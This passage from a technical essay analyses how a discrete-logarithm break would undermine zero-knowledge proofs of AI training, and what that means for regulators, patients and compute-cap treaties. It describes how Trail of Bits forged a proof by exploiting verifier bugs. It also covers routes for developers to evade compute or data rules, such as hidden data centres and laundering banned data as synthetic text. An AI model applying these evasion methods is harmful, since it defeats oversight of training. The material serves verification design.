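| *ZKPROV* (2025) | HyperNova and KZG commitments | Broken. | Not guaranteed if the KZG commitments lack random coefficients. |
| Ray and El Jazmi (2025) | A STARK | Holds if the hash function is secure. | Holds only with masking and salting. |
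| ZKBoost, by Melissaris and colleagues (2026) | VOLE | Holds if the session's setup resists quantum attack. | Holds if the session's setup resists quantum attack. |
| Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues (2026, proposal) | Hashes, STARKs and signatures | Holds, apart from sampling errors, with quantum-resistant signatures and no Groth16 wrapper. | Computational, and holds if the hash functions hide their inputs. |
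| zkLLMPoT, by Liang and colleagues (2026) | Pedersen commitments | Broken. | Holds, because the commitments hide perfectly. |

### How far this is from a frontier run

None of these systems has proved a frontier training run. zkDL and Kaizen proved updates to networks with 10 million parameters, while Llama 3.1 has about 40,000 times as many. The fine-tuning proofs mentioned earlier reach 13 billion parameters, but only for a method that leaves most of the weights unchanged. Allen and colleagues point out that training is much harder to prove than a single use of a model, because it runs for a long time, each step depends on earlier ones, and it often involves randomness.

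*Founding Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training on Optimum Vicinity*, by Tan, Gascón and colleagues, bases its proof on how close the final model is to the optimum, without proving the training steps. In the one-weight example, the slope of the error is zero only at w = 5, so a slope near zero shows that the weight is close to 5, however training got there. This works well for simple models with a single optimum. Large neural networks can have many places where the slope is close to zero, so the same test provides much less information about them.

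Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that checking every multiplication in one step of a Llama-sized run would require about 5.5×10^18 constraints, or basic equations. At the speed they assume for 1,024 graphics processors, this would take 174 years. Checking only a sample of the entries would take about seven hours and cost about $14,000. Doing this for all 100,000 steps would cost $1.4 billion, 14 times the assumed training budget of $100 million. They therefore suggest full checks of only ten steps and thousands of smaller checks, for about $326,000 in total.

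Training itself is expected to be 2 to 10% slower, mainly because the processors would have to add numbers in a fixed order. Floating-point rounding depends on the order of addition, so without this rule the developer couldn't reproduce the committed results exactly. This slowdown was measured on eight processors with a 7-billion-parameter model, while the figures for proving are estimates.

The design doesn't yet cover reinforcement learning, training across several data centres, or mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each token. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues think a working prototype could be ready in about three years. The riskiest of their 13 open problems is proving the backward pass in the processors' own floating-point arithmetic, and their first target is a language model with one million parameters.

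## Whether a proof accepted before the break can still be trusted

Suppose the hospital company files a Groth16 proof in December 2026, and in 2033 somebody announces a discrete-logarithm break. The old proof still passes the verifier's check, but so would a forgery. Thaler argues in his a16z crypto article that the regulator can go on relying on it. In his view, any zero-knowledge SNARK made before a suitable quantum computer existed is trustworthy, even if it uses elliptic curves, because nobody could have found a convincing proof of a false statement until then. The argument has two premises:

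1. Nobody can forge a proof without a discrete-logarithm break.
2. This proof existed before anyone had such a break.

Thaler's conclusion that the proved statement is "definitely true" is too strong, because the first premise has exceptions and the second can be hard to establish. The strength of the evidence depends on q, the probability that a company that broke the rule could still have produced an accepted proof by the filing date, by any method. A company that obeyed the rule can always produce one, so the proof multiplies the odds of compliance by 1/q. A regulator that started at even odds should now be 99% sure of compliance if q is 1%, about 83% sure if q is 20%, and still 50% sure if q is 100%.

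After a break, the company can open an old Pedersen commitment to different weights, so even a genuine proof from 2026 could seem to cover a different model that the company sells in 2033. Including a hash of the weights in the original statement would prevent this.

### Dating the proof

The simplest dated record is the regulator's own archive. If the regulator stored the filing in 2026 and nobody has tampered with the archive since, the regulator knows that the proof existed by then. Courts, patients and foreign governments have to trust the regulator about the date.

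A timestamping service can give outsiders more assurance about the date of a filing. The company sends the service a hash of the filing, and the service adds the time and signs both. But if the service signs with an elliptic-curve key, a forger can find that key by computing one more discrete logarithm, and then put a 2026 date on a proof made in 2033. The service could use hash-based signatures instead. Thaler gives their size as 7 to 8 kilobytes, compared with 64 bytes for an elliptic-curve signature, but the difference hardly matters for one filing.

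A dishonest service could still backdate a filing for a bribe. To prevent this, the service can put the hashes of all filings in a Merkle tree and print the root in a publication that many people keep copies of. A company called Surety began doing this in the classified pages of The New York Times in 1995. With a million filings in the tree, each company needs to keep only 20 neighbouring hashes, or 640 bytes, to show that its filing was there. To add a filing to an old tree, a forger would have to find one that matches an existing hash, which takes about 2^128 steps even with Grover's search.

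The root can also go into a blockchain, though some blockchains suit this better than others. Bitcoin uses elliptic-curve signatures for payments but relies on hashing to order its blocks. To backdate a root, a forger would have to re-mine every later block and then persuade everyone to discard their own copies of the chain. Ethereum orders its blocks by votes that validators sign with elliptic-curve keys. Babbush and colleagues list deep rewrites of Ethereum's history among the possible results of a quantum attack on more than half of its validators. Old copies of the chain would still show the original order, but people would then be relying on those copies rather than on the chain itself.

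The timestamp should cover the statement, the verification key and the verifier software as well as the proof. Anyone can run a private Groth16 setup today, keep the trapdoor, and use it to forge proofs of false statements that verify under the resulting key. If the record doesn't show which key the regulator was using in 2026, a timestamped proof could be one of these forgeries.

### A break that nobody announces

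The second premise concerns when a forger could first compute discrete logarithms, which may be well before the public learns that this is possible. This is a realistic worry. On December 5, 2026, Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI about weaknesses that researchers at the two companies separately found in some of the cryptography protecting the internet. The companies say the weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics and "have always existed". They also say the findings don't affect NIST's post-quantum standards and aren't an immediate threat to the public. They have restricted access to the findings and are not publishing their methods or the exact dates of discovery.

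The government has been no more specific. The NSA and two other US offices had issued a joint statement three days earlier. Paoletto reports in *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* that the NSA did not specify which systems the discoveries affect. In its guidance, the agency tells operators of sensitive networks to remove several encryption methods, but Matishak and Martin point out that it does not say anyone has broken or weakened them. Soghoian (2026) writes in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* that, as he understands it, the people who know the details are sworn to secrecy. These announcements do not show whether the curves used in Groth16 and PLONK are affected.

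A regulator can't assume that a break happened when it was announced. Outsiders might notice someone building a quantum computer large enough to attack these curves, because it would be a big engineering project. But a mathematical shortcut might need only ordinary computers, and if the weakness has always existed, someone else could have found it years earlier. Governments can keep such secrets for a long time. British intelligence invented public-key cryptography in the early 1970s and didn't admit it until 1997. Individuals may have a reason to stay quiet too. Gidney writes that once code-breaking machines exist, publishing a proof that only you know a much more efficient attack would tell violent people whom to threaten.

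The regulator can still estimate q, the chance that this particular company had access to a break when it filed. This is lower than the chance that anyone had one. Suppose the break becomes public in 2033, and the regulator puts the chance that the company had access at 1% in 2026 and 20% in 2032. If the regulator starts from even odds that the company's claim is true and ignores other ways to cheat, it should be 99% sure of the claim if the proof was filed in 2026 and 83% sure if it was filed in 2032. It should start with a higher q for a developer that belongs to a state with a large intelligence service.

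### Forward forgery and retroactive loss of trust

In the 2026 report *Post-Quantum Risk in Deployed Zero-Knowledge Architectures*, the Swiss cryptologist Andreas Renz distinguishes two ways a break does damage. In forward forgery, someone makes a new false proof and an old verifier accepts it. In what Renz calls retroactive trust erosion, old proofs lose their value as evidence because nobody can tell them apart from forgeries. He calls the overall threat "collect now, forge later", by analogy with "harvest now, decrypt later".

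Marin Ivezic, who writes PostQuantum, accepts most of Renz's analysis but thinks the second kind of damage is narrower than it sounds. A blockchain that still works can show that it accepted a proof before the break, and a later forgery doesn't change blocks that are already final. Proofs kept without any such record lose the most trust.

Ivezic also objects to the name. Verification keys and proofs are usually public, so a forger has nothing to collect. He prefers "Trust Now, Forge Later", the current version of a name he introduced for digital signatures in 2018. *What Is Trust Now, Forge Later (TNFL)?* defines it as the risk that someone with a quantum computer could retroactively forge signatures people create today.

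Ivezic is right that a forger doesn't need to collect old proofs, since the trapdoor can be computed from the public parameters. The regulator has more reason to collect proofs now, because it will later want dated copies. His name for the threat also emphasizes verifiers, which remain open to attack as long as they accept the old kind of proof. A regulator that stops accepting Groth16 proofs in 2030 ends forward forgery from that day, even if the curve is broken in 2033. Encrypted data, by contrast, is at risk for as long as it is sensitive.

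### What an undated proof supports

After a break, an undated proof is no evidence for anybody. An honest prover and the simulator are equally likely to produce any given Groth16 proof, so no one can tell from the proof which of them made it. An honest company that kept its old proof but has no record of the date can't use it to answer an accusation.

The same is true of the accuser. Suppose an employee leaks an internal proof that the company trained on stolen patient records. Before the break, the company would struggle to explain the proof away, but afterwards it can reply that anyone with the trapdoor could have made it. Cryptographers call this deniability, and it is sometimes desirable. Mail servers commonly sign the messages they send, which lets a thief prove to a newspaper that stolen emails are genuine. If a server regularly replaced its signing keys and published the old ones,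 anyone could forge old messages, and the thief's proof would be worthless. A discrete-logarithm break makes undated training proofs deniable in the same way, whether or not the companies want that.

A timestamp removes this protection. A company that timestamps all its internal proofs in a newspaper can defend itself better in 2033, but anyone who steals the proofs and timestamps can also show that the proofs predate the break. The company may therefore want to timestamp only the proofs it files. It also loses deniability for its records if the filing contains an unsalted hash of them, because a thief can show that the stolen records match the hash.

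### Google's proof and a better forgery

The first premise failed in April 2026, without any quantum computer, for a proof that Babbush and colleagues, a team led by Google, had published in March about their secret attack circuits. The team also published a SHA-256 hash of each circuit and generated the 9,024 test inputs from the circuit itself, so they couldn't choose easy ones. A circuit that failed on more than 1% of all inputs would pass every test with a probability of at most 0.99^9,024, or about 2^−130.

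On April 17, Trail of Bits published a proof that it had a circuit better than Google's on every measure. *We beat Google's zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis* explains that the firm exploited two flaws in the program that tested the circuits. The program identified each type of operation by a number from 0 to 17, but didn't check that the numbers it received were in this range. It normally jumped first to code that counted a gate and then to code that performed it. A carefully chosen number outside the range made the first jump land directly in the code that performed the gate, so the program performed the gate without counting it.

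The second flaw concerned the Toffoli gate, which replaces a target qubit t with t XOR (a AND b), where a and b are two other qubits. The program let all three be the same qubit. Since t XOR (t AND t) is always 0, this erased the qubit, which no reversible quantum gate can do. Trail of Bits could then build its circuit from ordinary logic gates. The reported Toffoli count was zero, although the circuit used 5,980,691 of these gates.

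The table gives the figures for one point addition.

| Circuit | Logical qubits | Toffoli gates | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Babbush and colleagues, fewer qubits | At most 1,175 | At most 2.7 million | Groth16 proof |
| Babbush and colleagues, fewer gates | At most 1,425 | At most 2.1 million | Groth16 proof |
| Trail of Bits | 1,164 | 0 | Groth16 proof |
| Schrottenloher, fewer qubits | 1,192 | About 2.4 million | Published design and code |
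| Schrottenloher, fewer gates | 1,446 | About 1.9 million | Published design and code |

The forged proof passed Google's original verifier under the same verification key as the real ones. Trail of Bits describes it as cryptographically indistinguishable from a proof of a real improvement. People could tell it was false because the firm explained the trick and reported an absurd count of zero Toffoli gates. Bischoff notes in *Why mathematicians are hiding research results in zero-knowledge proofs* that an algorithm without Toffoli gates couldn't perform the necessary logic. If a dishonest team had reported two million gates and kept quiet about the trick, nobody could have detected the lie from the proof. Timestamps wouldn't have helped either, since the true proofs and the false one all date from the spring of 2026.

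Other researchers soon supplied better evidence, starting with Schrottenloher's published circuits. By September, Long and colleagues had a comparable circuit with 1,162 qubits and about 1.68 million gates. *Efficient Record-and-Replay Arithmetic for Quantum Elliptic-Curve Point Addition* (2026) reports another that made no errors on 100,000 new test cases. Anyone who doubts that such small circuits exist can now examine these designs and ignore the Groth16 proofs. The designs don't show, however, that Google had its circuits in March. Google could show that by publishing the circuits. Anyone could then hash them, compare the results with the published hashes, and run the tests, even after a discrete-logarithm break.

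Independent discovery can't restore trust in a training proof in this way. Google's main claim was that small circuits exist, and it doesn't matter who finds them. The hospital regulator, however, wants to know what one company did with particular records. If another company trains a similar model on approved data, that shows only that the first company could have obeyed the rule. If somebody finds a bug like this in the software behind the first company's proof, the regulator has to go back to that company.

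### Retiring the old verifier

Ivezic recommends, following Renz, that operators run an old and a new verifier side by side for a limited time and then stop accepting old proofs. Both kinds of proof should refer to the same public statement. He adds that operators should publish the end date in advance, because otherwise they will probably put off the decision. The arrangement has to end before the break, because a system that accepts either kind of proof will accept forgeries of the weaker kind.

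Renz estimates that a full replacement takes three to five years, including design, audits and coordination. It may take longer, judging by the hash function SHA-1. NIST began phasing out SHA-1 for signatures in 2011, effective at the end of 2013, but many systems still supported it years after the first public collision in 2017. According to Matishak and Martin, a US executive order of June 2026 requires the most important systems to replace their key exchange by 2030 and their digital signatures by 2031. Regulators have the authority to set a similar deadline for training proofs, whereas nobody has the authority to set one for a public blockchain.

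Regulators also need a rule for the proofs they already hold. Ivezic contrasts two policies: accepting a proof if it was valid when the company filed it, or requiring it to remain valid under the current verifier. The second policy requires new proofs. The first requires reliable dates, and the regulator must also keep software it no longer uses for new filings. For example, Babbush and colleagues changed how they hashed their circuits between two versions of their paper. The circuits stayed the same but the published hashes changed, and checking the old ones requires the old code.

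### Proving again

A company can replace a doubtful proof with a new one as long as it still has the witness. Babbush and colleagues did this in April, when they fixed their program and published new proofs about the same circuits, under a new verification key. A company replacing a proof about a training run could also move from Groth16 to a masked and salted STARK.

Keeping the witness is harder for a training run than for a circuit. At two bytes per weight, one copy of a model with 405 billion weights takes up 810 gigabytes. Saving a copy after each of 100,000 training steps would take 81 petabytes, and the optimizer's records could multiply that several times. Saving only every thousandth copy would take 81 terabytes, and the company could recompute the steps in between, but only if the arithmetic is exactly reproducible, as in the design of Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues. The company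 also has to keep the training data and all the random numbers behind its commitments.

Storing all this is a risk in itself. A Groth16 proof hides the patient records forever, but a thief who breaks into the company's archive can read them directly. Patients may also withdraw their consent, and once the company has deleted a record, it can no longer produce proofs about the original dataset that require that record's contents.

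If the original filing used a Pedersen commitment, the company has to act before the break, because afterwards the commitment is no longer binding and even a sound STARK about it would be no evidence about the original weights. While the commitment is still binding, the company can publish a salted hash of the weights and prove that the hash and the commitment contain the same ones. This linking proof can itself use Groth16, if the company gives it a reliable date. The company can then use the hash to make new proofs about the old model at any time, and the regulator no longer needs to know when the curve was broken.

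### Two proofs at once

A company that doesn't want to keep the witness can file both a Groth16 proof and a STARK from the start. If the regulator requires both to be valid, a cheating company has to forge both, so its chance of success is no higher than its chance of forging the stronger one. If the regulator accepts either, the company only has to forge the weaker one.

Requiring both proofs can weaken secrecy, because an observer can study each of them. If an observer can tell the first proof from a simulated one with an advantage of at most δ₁, and the second with an advantage of at most δ₂, the advantage against the pair is at most δ₁ + δ₂. For Groth16, δ₁ is zero, so the secrecy of the pair depends entirely on the STARK. An unmasked STARK would leak as much in the pair as it would alone.

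The two proofs must also refer to the same hash of the weights. If the Groth16 proof used a Pedersen commitment and the STARK used a separate hash, the company could put a different model in each. After a discrete-logarithm break, it could forge the Groth16 proof for the model it sells and provide an honest STARK for the other.

A company that wraps its STARK in a Groth16 proof, as Babbush and colleagues did, could publish only the outer proof, store the STARK privately, and put a salted hash of it in the dated filing. If the curve used by Groth16 is later broken, the company can show the STARK to the regulator in confidence, even if it has not kept the training data. The regulator should check the STARK once at the time of filing, because the hash alone doesn't show that the stored file contains a valid proof.

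A second proof does not help if both proofs are about the same faulty program. The Trail of Bits circuit would also have passed with a STARK. The regulator would need a second program, written by different people, to guard against this.

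## Which property matters for which training rule, and to whom

In the audits that Liang and colleagues describe, the trainer may do anything to get a false claim accepted, so the auditor relies on soundness. The auditor follows the procedure but may try to work out the weights and data from the messages it receives, so the trainer relies on zero-knowledge.

People who neither produce nor check the proof also depend on these properties. A hospital that buys the model because the regulator accepted the proof is harmed if the proof was forged. Patients need zero-knowledge to keep their records private, but they also need soundness if the company promised to leave their records out of training. How much each could lose depends on the training rule.

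### A cap on training compute

Suppose a treaty caps each training run at 10^26 arithmetic operations. A developer could prove that its weights came from 100,000 steps of at most 10^21 operations each. The statement being proved also has to fix the starting weights, for example by deriving them from a published random seed. Otherwise the developer could train for 200,000 steps, call the result its starting weights, and give a valid proof of only the next 100,000.

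A forged proof would hide the extra steps, but chips would still have to spend time running them. At 4×10^14 useful operations per second per chip, a run at the cap takes 69 million chip-hours, or 29 days on 100,000 chips. A run three times as large would take the same chips 87 days.

Scher and Thiergart describe how inspectors could check whether a data centre has broken a training rule. The data centre keeps a register of what its chips did, and inspectors repeat some of the listed work on computers that both sides trust. The operator then shows that too few chip-hours remain for a violation. This is hard between rival states, partly because they would first have to build computers they both trust.

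Another option is to limit the connections between chips. A group of 128 chips could have fast links inside the group but only a slow link to the outside, fast enough for sending text to users but not for sharing training updates with other groups. Inspectors could check this without seeing any code, though they would need access to the building.

Some of this evidence could fail at the same time as the proof. Scher and Thiergart also discuss chips that report their location and sign the reports with a secret key, and warn that anyone who extracts the key can fake the location. If the chips sign with elliptic-curve keys, a discrete-logarithm break lets a cheater calculate each secret key from its public key without touching the chip. Baker and colleagues call their six layers of verification largely independent, but any layers that rely on elliptic-curve signatures would fail together. In-person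 chip counts would not fail this way because they don't rely on signatures.

A leak would reveal far more than the rule requires the developer to disclose, because the cap concerns one number while the witness contains the weights, the data and every intermediate result. Baker and colleagues consider information about who owns which data centres much less sensitive than information about what runs in them. A treaty could therefore enforce a cap mainly by counting chips and chip-hours, and use proofs only where the counts leave doubt.

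### A ban on certain data

Counting chip-hours does little to enforce a ban on using certain training data. If one in a million training examples in the earlier run were a stolen patient record, training on those records would take only about 69 of the run's 69 million chip-hours. Baker and colleagues think their methods could verify a rule about 90% of a frontier model's training data, but not necessarily a rule about all of it, since a developer can break the stricter rule with very little computing power.

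A forged proof would conceal which records the developer used. An auditor who suspects particular records can still check whether the model has an unusually low loss on them. One record gives weak evidence, since some texts are easier to predict than others. Suppose losses on similar records typically vary by 0.5, and training on a record lowers its loss by 0.1. With one suspected record and one comparison record, the losses would typically differ by about 0.7 by chance, which would hide the effect. With 1,000 of each, the average losses would typically differ by only about 0.02 by chance, so a difference of 0.1 would be strong evidence that the developer trained on the suspected records.

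This method works only if the auditor has a list of suspected records and can trust the measured losses. If the company proves the losses with Liang and colleagues' system, it can fake them too if it can compute discrete logarithms. The auditor would have to require a hash-based proof or run the model on a computer the company can't tamper with. A company could also rewrite stolen records before training so that the model doesn't memorize their wording. Whistleblowers may be the best remaining source of evidence.

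Proofs about data can also fail if the signatures on the data are forged. The framework of Balan and colleagues starts by checking digital signatures that show where the raw data came from. If hospitals sign their records with elliptic-curve keys, a developer who can compute discrete logarithms can forge a hospital's signature on stolen records. A sound STARK would then correctly prove that every record has a valid signature, but not that the hospitals supplied the records. The regulator can avoid this by publishing a hash of the approved dataset in advance and requiring the proof to refer to that hash.

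Balan and colleagues also discuss proofs of unlearning, in which a developer shows that it has removed particular training examples from a model. A company that forged such a proof could keep using the old weights while telling a patient who had withdrawn consent that her record no longer affected the model.

A leak does the most harm to the people described in the data, and they can do the least about it. A patient can't change her medical history the way a company can change a compromised password or train a new model. Of the three rules, the data ban depends most on both soundness and zero-knowledge, because regulators have few other ways to catch a forged proof and patients have no remedy for a leak.

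### A required result on a safety test

Suppose a model must refuse at least 99% of a set of harmful requests before its developer may release it. A developer whose model refuses only 60% could forge a proof that it passed. But once the model is public, anyone can send it similar requests, and an inspector could expose the forgery this way in an afternoon. If the model refuses each request with a probability of 60%, the chance that it refuses 20 in a row is 0.6^20, or about 1 in 27,000.

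Testing a model is harder if the developer is trying to deceive the inspector. Baker and colleagues point out that a dishonest developer might recognize test requests and handle them differently. Outsiders also can't test a model that its developer uses only internally, such as one that writes code for cyberattacks. Scher and Thiergart suggest running the model in a secure part of the chip that can confirm that the test uses the same code and weights as later use. They doubt that existing chips are secure enough to resist a well-resourced state.

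The test questions may also need protection. Liang and colleagues' protocol includes the test texts in the public statement. The trainer could train its next model to do well on them, so the auditor needs new questions each time. Publishing questions about biological weapons may be dangerous, but nobody can check the proof without them.

A leak from a proof of this kind would expose the weights and the intermediate calculations. The witness doesn't include the training data, so patients are safer than under a proof of the whole run, but anyone who gets the weights can still search them for memorized records.

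### How long weights and records stay sensitive

Frontier weights can lose much of their commercial value within months, once a rival releases an equally good model that anyone can download. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how long open-weight models take to catch up, using a common index of test scores. For each open-weight model, the delay runs from the first day a publicly available closed model scored at least as well to the day the open-weight model came out.

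| Open-weight model | Days behind at release |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 71 |
| Kimi K3 | 95 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 130 |
| Amazon Ergo | 175 |

On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind. Raschka notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, so the true lag may be longer. The index also measures general ability, whereas a hospital model trained on records that nobody else has might keep its value for years. A rival could also learn from stolen weights about methods the developer still uses in later models.

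Weights can remain dangerous after they stop being valuable. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry) finds that GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model at hacking, scores about as well as closed models did six or seven months earlier. Yet *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Lee, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 built working attacks on six releases of Firefox for about $1,000 each, using security fixes that the browser's developers had published but not yet delivered to users.

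A leak of old weights does less harm if anyone can already download an equally dangerous model, so a company's weights from 2027 may add little to what criminals can do in 2031. A leak could still do harm if the developer withheld the model because it could help people make biological or chemical weapons, and no open-weight model has matched it. That harm could also last longer than the harm from a leaked hacking model, because people's vulnerability to these weapons can't be fixed the way a software flaw can.

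Medical records stay sensitive much longer than a commercial lead lasts. Someone who is 30 in 2027 and lives to 85 has a reason to keep a diagnosis private until 2082, and a hereditary disease also concerns their children. Those 55 years are more than 200 times as long as Kimi K3.1 Pro's 93-day lag. A company that trains on medical records therefore needs a proof that will hide them for the rest of the century, while perhaps a few years is enough for a company protecting only its commercial lead.

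### The case for putting secrecy first

If a proof filed in 2027 reveals a patient's diagnosis, the regulator can delete its own copy in 2031, but nobody can recall the copies that others have made. If the proof system instead turns out to be forgeable, the regulator can stop accepting it and require a different one. The company can then prove the old claim again if it has kept the witness.

Replacing cryptography can also be quicker than organizations expect. In their joint statement, Anthropic and OpenAI say they have moved the deadline for their migration from several years away to the first half of 2027, with critical systems finishing earlier. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) describes the ability to change algorithms, often called agility, as a better measure of readiness than faith in any one algorithm. A regulator can prepare by writing rules that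 don't name a proof system, but neither agility nor such rules can protect a secret that has already been exposed.

The harm from a leak also falls on the patients, who had no say in choosing the proof system and probably never heard of it. The regulator, by contrast, chose which proofs to accept and can protect itself with inspections, dated archives and second proofs.

But a new verifier doesn't undo decisions people made based on the old one. If the hospital model was trained on unreliable records, doctors may have followed its advice for four years before anyone noticed. The regulator can replace the verifier in time only if it learns of the break early enough, and someone who has found a break has good reasons to keep it secret. Putting secrecy first therefore makes most sense if the prover is unlikely to have a secret break and the regulator can correct a false approval later.

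### The case for putting soundness first

Neither condition holds for a treaty between major powers. A state may secretly build the first large quantum computer and use it to forge proofs that it obeyed the treaty, whereas a hospital company would have to buy, steal or rent access to a discrete-logarithm break. Scher and Thiergart assume throughout that the cheaters are well-resourced states.

The damage may also be permanent. Baker and colleagues list easier access to weapons of mass destruction and loss of control over AI among the risks that could lead states to sign such agreements. Suppose a state secretly trains a model far above the cap. By the time its treaty partner discovers this two years later, the state may have copied the model to many places or used it to design weapons. The partner can change its verifier, but that won't eliminate the model or recover the two years in which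 the partner limited its own work.

A treaty partner might accept some leakage in exchange for soundness, especially if the leaked weights would soon be out of date. But a state that fears its secrets will leak may never sign. Leaked weights could also spread a dangerous model to countries outside the treaty, which would be as irreversible as a violation.

Choosing between Groth16 and a masked, salted STARK means comparing two expected losses. With Groth16, the main quantum risk is f·V, where f is the chance that the prover breaks the rule and conceals it with a forged proof, and V is the damage from the violation. With the STARK, the main risk is h·L, where h is the chance that the hash function stops hiding the witness while its secrecy still matters, and L is the damage from the leak. The invented numbers below show why reasonable people could choose differently.

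| | f | V | f·V | h | L | h·L |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital company | 0.1% | 10 | 0.01 | 1% | 50 | 0.5 |
| Treaty between rivals | 5% | 1,000 | 50 | 0.1% | 100 | 0.1 |

With these numbers, the hospital regulator should choose Groth16 and the treaty partners should choose the STARK. But if the regulator raises f to 10%, because it expects a break soon and doubts it will retire the verifier in time, f·V becomes 1 and the STARK is the better choice. I expect the treaty result to hold under most reasonable changes to the numbers, because it follows from the prover's own access to a quantum computer.

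### A proof from 2027 and a break in 2031

Suppose the hospital company files its proof in March 2027, and somebody announces a discrete-logarithm break in 2031. That date is an assumption, and a break could come sooner. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) quotes Matthew Prince, the head of the internet company Cloudflare, who was briefed on the discoveries that the US government announced in December 2026. Prince advised people to assume that the discoveries affect anything that uses elliptic curves or RSA, an older encryption method. He gave no details, so his advice is only a precaution.

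Suppose also that the software is correct, the setup was honest, and the statement refers to salted hashes of the weights and records. The regulator has kept a dated copy of the filing. The table shows what each party can rely on after the announcement.

| Party | Groth16 | Masked and salted STARK | Unmasked STARK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator and hospitals | The 2027 proof, if they trust its date and doubt that the company had an early break. They can't rely on new Groth16 proofs. | The 2027 proof and new ones, with or without dates. | The same as for a masked STARK. |
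| Company | Its weights stay hidden from anyone who studies the proof. It needs the dated copy to defend itself. | Its weights stay hidden while the hash function hides its inputs. Any copy of the proof will do for its defence. | Any copy of the proof will do for its defence, but the proof may have leaked information about the weights since 2027. |
| Patients | Their records stay hidden permanently. | Their records stay hidden while the hash function hides its inputs. | They have no assurance of privacy, and never had any. |

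Suppose that in 2032 a patient accuses the company of training on her record after she withdrew consent. With Groth16, the regulator would have to fetch its copy of the proof from 2027 and estimate the chance that the company could already forge proofs then. With either kind of STARK, the regulator can check any copy and doesn't have to consider who had a quantum computer in 2027.

A Groth16 proof does not threaten the patient's privacy, even if every hash function fails. With the masked STARK, her privacy depends on the hash function continuing to hide its inputs. If she was 30 when the company filed in 2027, it must keep hiding them until 2082. Those 55 years are about twice as long as SHA-256 had existed when the company filed.

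Under the unmasked STARK, the quantum break makes no difference to her, because an attacker could have studied the proof on an ordinary computer from the day of filing. If a birth date, a sex and a diagnosis code take about 30 bits per record, a 200-kilobyte proof can hold at most about 54,000 records. A real proof would probably reveal far less, but the company has no theorem that guarantees this.

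The same dates would cause more trouble under a treaty. Suppose a state files a Groth16 proof every quarter, breaks the curve at the start of 2029, and keeps this secret until the start of 2031. It could have forged any of the eight proofs it filed in between, and reliable timestamps wouldn't help its treaty partner tell which. The partner would have to rely on inspection records and intelligence from those two years. If the state had instead filed masked STARKs that didn't depend on elliptic-curve signatures, breaking the curve wouldn't have helped it forge them.

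### Training that nobody declared

Even a flawless proof of training is no evidence about undeclared runs. Baker and colleagues divide verification into four tasks: checking that declared work happened as described, that it obeyed the rules, that known data centres did no other large-scale work, and that no hidden data centres exist. A proof of training can help with the first two.

A sensible cheat chooses the violation that inspectors are least likely to catch. If they would catch a false declaration 99.99% of the time but a hidden data centre only 30% of the time, the cheat will build a hidden data centre and have a 70% chance of success, which a better proof system wouldn't change.

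Scher and Thiergart recommend tracking chips from the factory onward instead of searching for secret buildings, because few companies make advanced chips and developers can spread one training run over many sites. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that the computing capacity added each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 per year since 2024. If this growth continued from 2027 to 2031, quarterly additions would become about 39 times as large. An inspector who lost track of 1% of the new chips in one quarter of 2031 would then miss as much computing power as 39% of the chips added in the same quarter of 2027.

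According to Bogaart and colleagues, about 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China. A treaty between the two countries would not cover the remaining 18% or so, and either side might rent some of it.

A developer can also use an undeclared training run to get around the rules on a declared one. Suppose it secretly trains a model on banned records, has that model write millions of medical texts, and gets the texts approved as synthetic data. It then trains a second model on them and truthfully proves that it used only approved data. A developer can get around a compute cap in the same way, by using a large hidden model to write the training texts for a small declared one. A regulator could require proof of where synthetic texts came from, but the developer could pass them off as human-written.

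A large training run needs engineers, electricians and managers, who are harder to hide than files, and any of them might talk. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes relatively simple and ready to use, although the programmes' success depends on how many people know about the violation and how loyal those people are.
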